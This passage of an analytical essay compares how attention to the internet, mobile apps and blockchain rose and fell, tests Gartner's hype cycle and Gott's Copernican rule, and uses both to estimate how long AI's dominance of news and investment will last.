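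Its rivals did little better. *Red Herring* and *Upside* lost more than half their advertising revenue in a year and cut staff, and *Fortune* shrank its technology section. *Fast Company* sold for an estimated $360 million in December 2000. Six months later Time Warner bought *Business 2.0* for about $60 million and merged it with another of its titles. Some magazines with nothing to do with the internet also closed that summer, including *Working Woman* and a 26-year-old magazine about old houses, so part of the decline came from a general advertising slump.

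According to the earlier version of Bhattacharya's paper, internet companies still got more news coverage than other companies after the market began to fall, but the news was now bad. A crash gives reporters events to cover, as a boom does, at least until the companies have gone.

#### September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 then took over the news almost completely. In a Pew Research Center survey, 74 per cent of Americans followed them very closely, and eight of the year's ten most closely followed stories were related to terrorism. The average share following a story rose from 23 per cent in the 1990s to 48 per cent in 2001. In Bybee and colleagues' analysis, terrorism took up almost none of *The Wall Street Journal* before the attacks and kept a high share for the remaining 16 years covered.

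Dot-com advertising had fallen to half its peak at least five months before the September 11 attacks, and the *Standard* had already closed, so the attacks can't have ended the boom. They may have prevented a revival by filling the front pages with more urgent news. Between 2000 and 2002, interest in international news rose by seven points and interest in science and technology fell by only one, so there is little sign that the war on terrorism drew readers away from technology. By then, most people who had followed the dot-coms for their share prices had presumably stopped anyway.

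### Absorption

Internet use kept growing after the speculative craze ended in 2001, even though there were fewer magazines about the internet and far less advertising for it. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2006* reports that 70 per cent of American adults had internet access at home in 2004, up from 59 per cent in 2001. The proportion who went online for news at least three days a week rose from 23 per cent in 2000 to 29 per cent in 2004.

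A saturation can therefore end by absorption, in which the technology becomes part of most other subjects. Writers produce fewer articles about the technology itself and more about shopping, music, elections or dating, in which they take it for granted. In a collapse, the money, events or hopes behind a subject fail, and people write about it less because less is happening.

| | Collapse | Absorption |
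|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Stalls or falls | Keeps growing |
| Articles mainly about it | Fall | Fall |
| Articles that mention it | Fall | Rise |
| What happens to its space | Other subjects take it back | Other subjects take it back, but the technology is now part of them |
| Speed | Months | Years |

A search for articles mainly about a technology can't distinguish a collapse of interest from the technology becoming a routine part of other stories. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a month, of which 40 are mainly about the internet and another 60 mention it. Five years later, 10 are mainly about it and another 290 mention it. A researcher who counted only the first kind would report that interest had fallen by three-quarters, even though the total number of articles mentioning the internet had tripled. In a collapse both numbers would fall, so researchers need to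 track them separately.

Kweon's *Internet News Frame* (2005) analysed news about the internet from 1989 to 2004 and divided the period into four stages: innovation, diffusion, commercial use, and social and cultural use. Coverage gradually shifted from the technology to what people did with it, and from broad themes to particular everyday episodes. The overall tone hardly changed, which is surprising given the swings that Bhattacharya and colleagues found, but they studied news about share offerings, a small and volatile part of internet coverage.

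In 1996, 64 per cent of people who got news online looked for technology news, more than for any other kind. Weather took over first place in 2000, and by 2004 technology had slipped to fifth. The early users were largely technology enthusiasts, and the people who joined them were more interested in the weather. Technology news probably still gained readers overall, because the online news audience grew much faster than technology's share of it fell.

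Two marketing professors at Wharton disagreed in August 2001 about what the closures meant. Peter Fader thought people were as interested in the information economy as they had been a year earlier, but that without advertising money "we'll just have to read less about it". Jerry Wind thought magazines devoted only to the new economy were doomed because consumers wanted to combine online services with their old ways of doing things. Both were at least partly right, Fader about the collapse in funding and Wind about the new economy being absorbed into the old one.

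Absorption also seems to be common for business software. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Manager's Guide to IT Innovation Waves* describes four waves that follow a new technology: attention, adoption (companies commit to it), implementation (they get it working) and value (they benefit from it). Attention is the shortest wave and peaks at about the same time as the rate of adoption. Implementation peaks later, and value later still. One example is enterprise resource planning software, which runs a company's accounts, stock and staffing on a single system. Companies rushed to buy it in the late 1990s, many had trouble installing it, and the excitement wore off even as the software became standard.

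According to the *Review*, part of the reason is that the analysts, consultants, conference organisers and journalists who promote new technologies can attend to only a few at a time. They drop one that has lost momentum to make room for the next, whether or not companies are still installing it. This applies Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of carrying capacity to the people who promote technology, and a technology can lose their attention years before it delivers most of its benefits. However, the four waves come from research on business technology, and the *Review* doesn't test them on newspaper coverage.

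The internet went through both endings, at different speeds. Advertising in *The Industry Standard* fell by half from its peak in less than a year. Absorption was too gradual to date. Home access was still growing in 2004, six years after the commercial boom took off, and no survey or article count shows the month when the internet stopped being news in its own right.

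## Mobile apps and blockchain

Mobile apps gradually became part of ordinary life, as the internet did, but with hardly any crash. Blockchain has crashed several times, and each time so far public interest has returned, but among fewer people.

### How apps took off

Apple opened its App Store for the iPhone in July 2008. Pew Research Center's *Half of adult cell phone owners have apps on their phones* reports that the share of American adults with a mobile phone who had downloaded an app rose from 22 per cent in September 2009 to 38 per cent in August 2011. Pew's *The Rise of Apps Culture* reports that 35 per cent of American adults had apps on their phones in 2010, but only 24 per cent used them.

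The supply of apps grew faster than demand. Between 2010 and 2012, the number of apps in Apple's store rose from 120,000 to 500,000 and the number in Google's from 30,000 to 400,000, according to the business news site Quartz.

Very little of this reached the front pages. Pew Research Center's *When Technology Makes Headlines* (2010) examined the lead stories of 52 American news outlets from June 2009 to June 2010. Technology made up less than 1.6 per cent of the coverage and ranked 20th of 26 subjects. The iPhone accounted for 6.4 per cent of the technology stories and the App Store for 1.4 per cent, or about six of the 437 that the researchers read closely. The App Store got at most 0.02 per cent of the lead coverage during its take-off. The danger of texting while driving got more space than the iPhone and the App Store combined.

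Technology was more prominent in some places online than in general news. Of the news stories that Twitter users linked to most each week, 51 per cent were about technology, compared with 11 per cent on blogs. Apps may have come close to saturating a few such places, as the internet did with the business press, but they came nowhere near saturating general news.

Attention to apps probably peaked in 2012 or 2013. A Quartz analysis of how thousands of venture-backed start-ups described themselves found the word "app" in nearly 30 per cent of descriptions in those years. Cult of Mac's *Google reached peak iPhone in 2012, but Apple won't be losing sleep* reports that Google searches for the iPhone peaked in September 2012, around the launch of the iPhone 5. Both measures have obvious faults, since start-ups' descriptions reflect what founders think investors want to hear, and searches for the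 iPhone don't directly measure interest in apps. But the measures come from quite different people and peak within about a year of each other, four to five years after the App Store opened.

### Interest cooled while use kept rising

By the end of 2015 the press had begun to lose interest. "App launches are no longer exciting," Fortune (2015) wrote, blaming app fatigue. The following June, the technology site Recode declared the boom over, in an article quoted in The Loop's *The app boom is over* (2016). Recode's article reported that American downloads from the 15 biggest app publishers had fallen by an average of 20 per cent in a month. Both articles also cited the finding that the typical American smartphone user installed no new apps in a given month.

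That statistic is poor evidence of fatigue, because people had behaved in much the same way near the start of the boom. In a May 2010 survey reported by MediaPost, 53 per cent of people who had ever downloaded an app had done so in the past 30 days, so about 47 per cent had not. The later figures come from Comscore, which measures online audiences, and are reported in Quartz's *Most smartphone users download zero apps per month*, Farber's *Almost Half of Smartphone Users Don't Download New Apps* (2016) and BrainStation's *Only Young People Actually Download New Apps, ComScore Data Finds*.

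| Year | Group | Installed no new app in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Americans who had ever downloaded an app | About 47% |
| 2014 | American smartphone users | Most |
| 2016 | American smartphone users | 49% |
| 2017 | American smartphone users | More than half |

The 2010 group leaves out people who had never downloaded anything, which should make the later figures look worse by comparison. Even so, there is no sign of a collapse. Most people have always installed the apps they wanted and then stopped looking for more. Journalists later noticed this habit and reported it as a decline.

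Comscore's *Have We Reached 'Peak App'?* (2016) concluded that the data did not yet show that the boom had ended, although the market was getting harder for newcomers.

App use kept growing throughout. Apps accounted for 40 per cent of the time Americans spent with digital media in early 2013 and 52 per cent in 2014. App sessions rose by 76 per cent in 2014, according to Digiday, although growth in news and games apps was tapering off. In 2017, smartphone apps alone accounted for half of all digital time. People around the world spent 5.3 trillion hours in apps in 2025, up 3.8 per cent from the previous year, according to gamedevreports in *Sensor Tower*. The average user spent 3.6 hours a day in apps and opened 34 different ones a month.

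So use was still rising in 2025, about 12 years after interest in apps as a subject had peaked. Estimates of downloads conflict. The research firm Appfigures, cited by 9to5Mac, estimates that downloads peaked at 135 billion in 2020, during the pandemic, and fell every year to 106.9 billion in 2025. The firm Sensor Tower counted 149 billion for 2025, a slight rise. Even if Appfigures is right, downloads fell only about a fifth in five years, and at that rate they would not reach half their peak until about 2035.

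Spending has grown much faster than use. Appfigures puts consumer spending on apps at $155.8 billion in 2025, up 21.6 per cent in a year. Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026) gives a far larger total because it includes goods and services that people buy through apps. It reports that this total has nearly tripled since 2019. Apple has an interest in reporting a large figure, but other estimates also show spending rising.

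#### Why there is no date for half the peak

There is no record for apps like the advertising pages that showed when attention to the internet had fallen to half its peak. The share of start-up descriptions containing "app" fell from nearly 30 per cent to under 25 per cent between 2013 and 2016, a loss of about a sixth. Searches for the iPhone don't give a date either. In a chart published by GlobeSt (2024), a property news site, searches in ordinary months were at about half their highest level, with regular spikes to between 80 and 100 per cent of it, but that level isn't necessarily the 2012 peak.

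Founders kept making apps after they stopped talking about them. Business Insider's *Here's more reason to believe the app boom is over* notes, from the same data, that many of the companies still built apps, but an app had become an expected part of any modern business. The internet was absorbed in the same way.

Several newer terms replaced the older ones in the descriptions. By 2016 nearly 5 per cent of venture-backed companies mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning, and the use of "artificial intelligence" had almost tripled in a year. "Virtual reality" had gone from almost nothing to 1 per cent. AI services were later sold through the app stores. In 2025 people spent more on non-game apps than on games for the first time, which Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026) attributes partly to AI services.

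### Blockchain's three peaks

Most data on attention to blockchain actually measure attention to Bitcoin. The longest series, in *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (Zatwarnicki, Stolarski and Lewoniewski, 2026), combines daily Google searches since 2015 with daily views of the English Wikipedia article on Bitcoin. Google gives daily figures only for short periods and scales each period separately, so the paper uses 90-day windows and puts them on one scale by comparing their 30-day overlaps.

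| Peak of attention | Searches (same scale throughout) | Wikipedia views a day | Peak value of all cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 62 | 231,000 | $0.69 trillion, January 2018 |
| February to May 2021 | 48 | 38,000 | $2.90 trillion, November 2021 |
| November to December 2024 | 39 | 13,000 | $4.22 trillion, October 2025 |

Each peak of attention was lower than the one before, although the market's 2025 high was six times its 2018 high.

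Interest in blockchain surged after appearing to fade in 2016. *The Startup Zeitgeist*, an analysis of applications to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that runs Hacker News, found that mentions of Bitcoin had fallen by 61 per cent in a year. Searches then rose about 25-fold between July 2016 and December 2017, and in that final month an iced-tea company renamed itself after the blockchain.

The market then lost 87 per cent of its value by mid-December 2018. Zatwarnicki and colleagues express each peak in attention as a multiple of its level on the day of the preceding "halving", when Bitcoin's software cuts the rate at which it issues new coins by half. These multiples imply that, at the May 2020 halving, searches were at a bit less than a quarter of their 2017 peak and Wikipedia views at about 4 per cent. Attention must have dropped below half of its peak well before then, but the exact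 date can't be worked out from the multiples.

By the same arithmetic, the search index was roughly 2, 15 and 22 on the halving days in 2016, 2020 and 2024, while Wikipedia views were about 9,600, 9,000 and 8,100 a day. The peaks shrank, but the ordinary level of searching rose, probably because more people now type "bitcoin" to check its price, as others type "ChatGPT" to open it, while fewer need an encyclopedia to explain bitcoin. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because halvings attract some searches themselves and small errors in joining the windows can add up over a decade.

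In Google's data, searches for Bitcoin appeared to jump eightfold for four weeks in the late summer of 2019, with no matching change in the price or in Wikipedia views. Zatwarnicki and colleagues treated those weeks as a probable error and left them out. Including them would have moved the 2016 to 2020 peak from December 2017 to September 2019.

#### NFTs and the metaverse

New subjects drove the attention in 2021. According to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, first-time interest in Bitcoin powered the 2017 boom, while the mid-2021 boom owed more to two other currencies, Ethereum and Dogecoin. Attention then turned to non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are blockchain records of who owns a particular item, such as a digital picture. There was related enthusiasm for the metaverse, a term from a 1992 science-fiction novel for a shared virtual world, and several companies were selling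 land in such worlds as NFTs.

Facebook's change of name to Meta in late October 2021 came closer to the end of the metaverse craze than to its start, though it is often taken as the start. According to MakeUseOf, searches for "metaverse" had already begun to climb steeply before the announcement and started falling soon after it. *Exploring the data of blockchain-based metaverses* (2023) nevertheless credits the new name with a surge of mainstream interest. Both accounts fit a pattern in which interest was already rising, got a final boost from the announcement and then declined.

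*Google Trends highlights the dramatic drop off in NFT searches* (World Economic Forum, 2022) reports that searches for "NFT" peaked in January 2022 and had more than halved by March. This fall to half took about two months, the fastest in either case. Searches for "metaverse" peaked at about a quarter of the NFT peak. In July 2024, GlobeSt found both terms near their lowest levels since their peaks.

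Kawai, Soska and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Digital Bubble*, tracked the flow of money in Decentraland, a virtual world divided into about 93,000 plots of land. The median price of a plot was less than $1,000 in 2020, about $15,000 in the last quarter of 2021 and $5,000 half a year later. It fell back to about $1,000 by the end of 2023 and to around $200 by early 2025.

Early on, plots in Decentraland cost less the further they were from popular places, as in a real city, even though visitors can teleport. In 2021 location stopped having much effect on prices, which suggests that people had begun to buy plots to resell. Early owners sold to them and made more than $10,000 a plot on average, while people who joined late typically lost about $1,000. The number of Reddit posts about Decentraland closely tracked the number of plots sold. As prices fell, a growing share of the Reddit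 discussion broke the site's rules.

### Does attention follow the price?

Researchers agree that attention and prices move together, but disagree somewhat about which moves first. *Wikipedia and Digital Currencies* (2019) reports a moderate correlation of 0.42 between Bitcoin's price and the daily views of its Wikipedia article. *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention* (Aslanidis, Bariviera and López, 2021) measures how much the history of one series helps to predict another. It finds that search attention and Bitcoin's returns each helped to predict the other for up to six days, but that the size of price swings helped more to predict attention than the reverse.

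Zatwarnicki and colleagues found that the weekly change in searches for "Bitcoin" had a correlation of 0.18 with the market's change in the week before and 0.07 with its change in the week after. Searches for "cryptocurrency" and views of two Wikipedia articles also correlated more strongly with the market's change in the week before. These correlations are all weak, and a shared cause, such as a news event, could produce them, but they are slight evidence that attention follows prices.

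Over months, however, attention peaked first. The 2021 peak in attention came 172 to 273 days before the peak in market value, and the 2024 peak came 304 to 329 days before. The two patterns are compatible if people respond more to sharp moves and milestones than to the price itself. In 2024, Wikipedia views peaked two days before Bitcoin first closed above $100,000. Somebody who looked up Bitcoin then had little reason to do so again when the price rose further the next year. Falls attract attention too, and the busiest day for searches since April 2024 was 6 February 2026, during a steep drop in price.

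### Which came first, the crash or ChatGPT

People sometimes describe AI as having pushed crypto and the metaverse off the stage. The dates don't support this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Searches for Bitcoin peak |
| Late October 2021 | Facebook becomes Meta, and searches for "metaverse" peak soon after |
| 8 November 2021 | The total value of cryptocurrencies peaks |
| January 2022 | Searches for "NFT" peak |
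| March 2022 | Searches for "NFT" are below half of their peak |
| Mid-2022 | Land in Decentraland sells for a third of its peak price |
| About 21 November 2022 | The value of cryptocurrencies reaches its lowest point, 74 per cent below the peak |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 to March 2023 | News about AI rises sharply |

Searches for NFTs had fallen by half more than eight months before ChatGPT was released. The cryptocurrency market hit bottom about nine days before the release, shortly after the exchange FTX went bankrupt. ChatGPT also took some time to build an audience. In GlobeSt's chart, searches for it in mid-December 2022 were at a fifth of the highest level they reached by July 2024.

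News coverage rose at the same time. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) shows that the number of headlines about ChatGPT and AI increased steeply from December to March. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the monthly average across a group of websites rose from 132 articles about AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 afterwards. Coverage grew about threefold at BuzzFeed and more than sixfold at Forbes, which already covered AI more than any other site in the group. Fox News had published hardly anything about AI before the release.

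If anything, blockchain was crowding out AI before 2022. *Ask Georges* (Beirne and Xandra, 2022), an analysis from the investment firm Two Sigma Ventures, found that 20 per cent of new companies described themselves as AI companies in 2017, but only 10 per cent did in 2021. Over the decade, cryptocurrency and blockchain firms grew from almost none to 16 per cent of start-ups. Leading investors were putting more than six times as much early-stage money into blockchain services as into AI. When the blockchain boom collapsed in 2022, technology reporters, conference organisers and investors had room for a new subject.

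#### Whether AI prevented a recovery

Attention to blockchain fell less between its 2021 and 2024 peaks than between its 2017 and 2021 peaks, when AI was a much smaller subject. If AI had stopped blockchain from regaining its audience, the second drop should have been larger. Peak searches fell by 23 per cent and then by 19 per cent. Peak Wikipedia views fell by 84 per cent and then by 66 per cent, even though chatbots had begun to answer questions that people used to take to Wikipedia.

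The two intervals show no sign that AI made Bitcoin's decline steeper, though two is a very small sample. Zatwarnicki and colleagues suggest other reasons for the smaller peaks. The public may need less explanation now, people may look things up on social media and in trading apps instead of Google, and more of the buying may come from institutions that don't use Google to decide.

AI's effect on interest in NFTs and the metaverse is less clear. Bitcoin's price passed its 2021 high shortly before April 2024, yet interest in both stayed low. AI may well have kept them from regaining technology coverage, but they might have attracted little coverage even without AI. Kawai and colleagues describe activity in the virtual city Decentraland as minimal by the end of 2023.

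### Where blockchain stands in 2026

Blockchain is in another slump. The total value of all cryptocurrencies reached a record in October 2025 and had fallen 52 per cent by the end of June 2026. Searches for XRP, one of the larger currencies, reached an all-time high in July 2025, in the same week as its price, and an all-time low a year later, according to International Business Times' *XRP Search Interest Hits All-Time Low One Year After Its $3.65 High* (2026).

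Companies are rebranding again, this time from blockchain to AI. International Business Times' *Crypto's Hottest Trade Has Been Underwhelming* (2026) reports that a growing number of firms that had made holding cryptocurrency their main business are making this change after both the currencies and the firms' own shares fell steeply.

Sharp price moves still lead people to search for Bitcoin on Google, though in modest numbers. On 20 November 2026, during a sell-off, "bitcoin price" drew about 2,000 searches in the United States and "btc" slightly more, while a data leak at JPMorgan Chase drew over 10,000. EconoTimes' *Google searches track bitcoin and property as Hacker News favors AI* (2026) adds that the headline behind the Bitcoin searches linked the sell-off to share offerings by Anthropic and SpaceX. A story about an AI proof received the most votes on Hacker News that day.

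### The two cases compared

| | Mobile apps | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 2009 to 2011 | 2017, after an earlier price boom in 2013 |
| Peak of attention | 2012 to 2013 | December 2017, with lower peaks in 2021 and 2024 |
| Fall to half the peak | Not by 2016, and no later date known | Before May 2020 for Bitcoin, about two months for NFTs |
| After the peak | Time spent in apps still rising in 2025 | Market value up sixfold by 2025, with crashes in between |
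| What replaced it | AI and virtual reality in start-ups' descriptions | NFTs and the metaverse, then AI |
| Second peak | None | Two so far |

Neither column looks much like Gartner's hype cycle. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, notes that smartphones appeared on the slope of enlightenment in Gartner's 2006 chart without ever having been shown at a peak. Blockchain has had too many peaks to fit the curve. Gerard's main complaint is that promoters cite the curve during every slump as proof that recovery must come next. The idea behind the curve goes back to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful. Fosdick had no measurements to support this observation, and he did not assume that every technology would become useful.

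The comparison suggests two lessons, both of which further data could overturn.

The first lesson is that attention tied to prices returns in bursts. Bitcoin has had three bursts of attention, each after a large move in the market. The lesson would be wrong if the next big move, in either direction, drew no more searches than a quiet month. It applies only to things that people still trade in quantity, because only those can have big price moves. Land in Decentraland, at $200 a plot, is unlikely to attract attention again.

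The other lesson is that attention that comes from people using a technology fades as the technology becomes ordinary. The evidence for this is thinner, since the best data series for apps shows attention falling by only a sixth in three years. A proper test would be to count newspaper articles mainly about apps separately from those that only mention them, for every year since 2008.

Some technologies fit both patterns. Everyday searches for Bitcoin appear to have grown between peaks even as the peaks shrank, perhaps because checking the price had become a habit. The iPhone is now a very ordinary product, but searches for it still jump from time to time.

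## How long AI's dominance is likely to last

In August 2024 the share prices of the Western companies leading the AI boom were 10 per cent below the previous month's peak, and more investors were doubting that AI would earn the profits they wanted. According to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, people in Silicon Valley responded by pointing to Gartner's hype cycle, in which excitement is followed by disappointment and then a comeback. If technologies reliably followed this cycle, it would give a rough timetable for AI.

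### How often technologies follow the hype cycle

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) describes how the investor Michael Mullany found no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts of emerging technologies and decided to write one. The technologies on the oldest chart, from 1995, had met very different fates. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, had become too common to attract comment. Emergent computing had disappeared from view. Speech recognition had looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer.

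Mullany, quoted by Gerard, concluded that the typical technology does not follow the cycle. People think it does because they unconsciously remember past predictions as more accurate than they were, and because they see successful technologies all around them and easily forget the failures.

The Economist extended this work by tracing breakthrough technologies over time, using data on where Gartner had placed dozens of technologies over the decades and its own calculations. Perhaps a fifth moved from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again. If rising again means reaching widespread use, about half of all the technologies slumped at some point (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Others, such as solar power and social media, spread without a slump.

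Mark Raskino, who co-wrote Gartner's book on the hype cycle, says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that about 40 per cent of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau. The Economist's lower figure is compatible with this, because some technologies reach the plateau without a slump.

Academic tests have gone no better for the chart. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined 46 technologies in Gartner's energy industry charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), it compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and searches. Steinert and Leifer wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir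 and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with what Gartner had reported. Dedehayir and Steinert thought researchers could keep the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery without necessarily keeping the hype cycle.

#### Why the chart looks better than it is

Suppose 50 technologies slump after a period of excitement, and 20 of them recover. Ten years later, people remember the 20 and have mostly forgotten the other 30, so anyone who collects examples from memory will conclude that slumps lead to recoveries. During the slump, however, nobody knows which technologies will recover, and the chance is only 40 per cent.

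Name changes can distort the count in the other direction. Raskino says that innovations sometimes come out of the trough under a new name, especially if they were overhyped. Companies once sold software over the internet as "ASP" and now sell it as "software as a service". A researcher who tracks names would count a failure and a new technology instead of a recovery, so the true share of slumps that end in failure may be a little below six in ten.

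Gartner's analysts use media mentions, along with stock-market activity and client enquiries, to place a technology on the curve, so the curve can't give an independent forecast of media coverage. Its placements are also open to dispute. When Raskino spoke to The Irish Times, Gartner had cloud computing at the top of the peak of inflated expectations. Looking back, The Economist describes cloud computing as rising in a nearly straight line, "with no euphoria and no bust".

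#### Why the chart gives no dates

A technology could follow the curve and still take almost any length of time to complete it. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) gives the firm's usual figure of three to five years, while Raskino says 10 to 30. By these estimates, counting from ChatGPT's release, generative AI would reach the plateau between late 2025 and 2052.

Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, finds the whole curve within the first 100 days after ChatGPT's launch. Truong scored the tone of tweets about ChatGPT and similar tools on a scale from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The average rose to about 0.37 by day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later and settled near 0.27. Truong matches these movements to the curve's peak, trough and recovery to a plateau.

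The tweets recovered only weakly, regaining less than a quarter of what they had lost. A rise, a dip and a partial recovery are also easy to find in any jagged line. The hundredth day was 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. If generative AI had reached its plateau by then, nearly all of the AI boom would have come after the chart ends.

### When hype ends and attention doesn't

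Gartner's hype cycle ratings of AI since 2024 are a good test of whether attention falls when hype does. In June 2024 Gartner judged that generative AI had passed the "peak of inflated expectations", according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. By August 2025 Gartner had placed it in the "trough of disillusionment", and only 43 per cent of organisations said their data was ready for AI (BigDATAwire, 2025).

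Attention to AI kept growing into early 2026. FactSet's count of earnings calls mentioning AI rose by 60 per cent between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. "AI" reached its highest monthly share of Hacker News titles in February 2026, about half a year after Gartner had placed generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment", the stage of its hype cycle in which interest falls.

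Gartner may still have been right about expectations, since coverage can stay high after they fall. A disappointed executive still has to tell investors what the company is doing with AI, and failed projects give reporters as much to write about as successful ones. Internet companies kept getting more coverage than other companies after the crash of 2000, although the news was bad. A crash in AI shares would probably increase coverage of AI at first.

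Hype can also move from one kind of AI to another. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations, a year after generative AI was in the trough of disillusionment. Agents are mostly built from the same language models, so the public sees one continuous story about AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes AI as a shifting collection of techniques, each with its own hype cycle, and its history as the sum of these overlapping cycles.

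The hype about agents may not last long either. Gartner (2026) reports that only 17 per cent of organisations have deployed agents, though more than 60 per cent expect to within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. By then, interest may have moved on to robots or software that shops for people, both of which Gartner already lists as fast-growing areas.

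### What past technologies would predict

AI's dominance of an arena can reasonably be said to end when its share of attention there falls below half its peak and stays below that level for at least six months.

The table applies the timing of the internet, apps and Bitcoin to AI, counting from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ranges are wide because the records give only the year when the internet boom and apps took off. For Bitcoin, the count starts in July 2016, before searches rose 25-fold.

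| Precedent | Take-off to peak | AI's peak would fall in | Take-off to half the peak | AI would reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, from 1998 | 1¼ to 2½ years | Early 2024 to mid-2025 | 1¾ to 3¼ years | Autumn 2024 to early 2026 |
| Mobile apps, from 2009 | 2 to 5 years | Late 2024 to late 2027 | More than 6 years | After late 2028 |
| Bitcoin, from July 2016 | About 1½ years | Spring 2024 | Less than 4 years | Before October 2026 |

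AI has not yet lost half its peak attention, as it would have by now if it had followed the internet or Bitcoin. Mentions of AI on earnings calls reached a record in early 2026, and AI's share of American venture funding was above 80 per cent in September. The remaining precedent is mobile apps, and if AI follows their timing, it will stay above half its peak until at least late 2028.

These results depend on debatable choices. If the internet's dominance began in 1995, with the first wave of newspaper interest, rather than in 1998, it lasted at least five or six years before falling to half, and a similar period for AI would last until late 2027 or later. The measures also differ, since the internet's dates come from magazine advertising and those for apps from start-ups' descriptions of themselves.

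Three cases are too few to predict how long AI's dominance will last, and researchers did not measure them all in the same way. They are also the cases people think of when looking for comparisons with AI, so they leave out technologies that held public attention too briefly to be remembered.

### Estimating from AI's age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age and nothing else. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, traces the idea to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned as follows:

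1. The visit came at a random moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50 per cent chance that it fell in the middle half of that life.
2. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the life has passed and three-quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past.
3. At the end of the middle half, three-quarters have passed and a quarter remains, so the future is a third as long as the past.
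4. There was therefore a 50 per cent chance that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years.

The Berlin Wall came down 20 years later. Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which applied it to the human species. The principle is named after Copernicus, who showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Gott similarly assumed that an observer has no special place in time.

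AI's dominance is four years old if it began with ChatGPT. A third of four years is about 1.3, and three times four is 12. The rule therefore gives a 50 per cent chance that it will end between the spring of 2028 and the end of 2038, a 25 per cent chance that it will end sooner and a 25 per cent chance that it will last longer. In general, the chance that something lasts at least *Y* times its present age again is

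1 / (1 + Y)

For one more year, *Y* is a quarter, which gives a probability of 80 per cent. Gott usually uses a 95 per cent interval, which here runs from about five more weeks to 156 more years and is far too wide to be useful.

#### Does the rule work?

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, tested the 95 per cent version on all 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. It was right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided. Of 44 plays and musicals running in New York that day, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits.

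These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. The 50 per cent version is a harder test because its limits are narrower. Gott's two articles give the past and future runs of six of the shows, and three closed within those limits. *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days and went on for 2,663 more, was one of the three, while *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had run for only 24 days and lasted another 765, well past the upper limit. The rule predicts three out of six, but six is a small sample and Gott chose the examples.

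The physicist Carlton Caves accepts that Gott's rule holds for a mixed collection of things but denies that it can predict how long any one of them will last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a bet he offered Gott in 1999. Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to university colleagues and picked the six over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, and Gott declined. All six dogs died before reaching twice their age.

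Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves thinks this reply concedes his point. Half of any mixed group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives, but someone who knows a dog is 14 shouldn't give it an even chance of reaching 28.

Caves argues that once the age is known, the right method is to take the lifetimes that seemed plausible beforehand, rule out those shorter than the present age and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The result matches Gott's rule only if the probability first assigned to a total lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². That assumption implies no typical lifetime, so it suits only cases in which nobody can identify a relevant time scale.

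Caves's argument is stronger for AI, because attention to a technology has time scales. Investors expect returns within years, and past booms lasted from two years to more than six. The method Caves recommends rules out two of the three precedents, the internet boom and Bitcoin, because both fell to half their peak within four years. Only apps remain, and that single case suggests that AI's dominance will last at least two more years.

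Gott's estimate assumes no time scale. To see which parts of it depend on that, suppose instead that dominance of this kind lasts a made-up average of four years and has the same chance of ending each month, however long it has already lasted.

| Chance that AI's dominance lasts at least | Gott's rule | Four-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more year | 80% | 78% |
| 2 more years | 67% | 61% |
| 4 more years | 50% | 37% |
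| 12 more years | 25% | 5% |

Gott's rule and the alternative agree closely about the next year or two but disagree widely about the 2030s. AI has an even chance of falling to half its peak by the end of 2030 under Gott's rule, and by the autumn of 2029 under the alternative. Because the two agree about the near term, the lower end of Gott's interval, about 1.3 years, is fairly reliable. The upper end, 12 years, depends almost entirely on the assumption.

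#### Is this a random moment?

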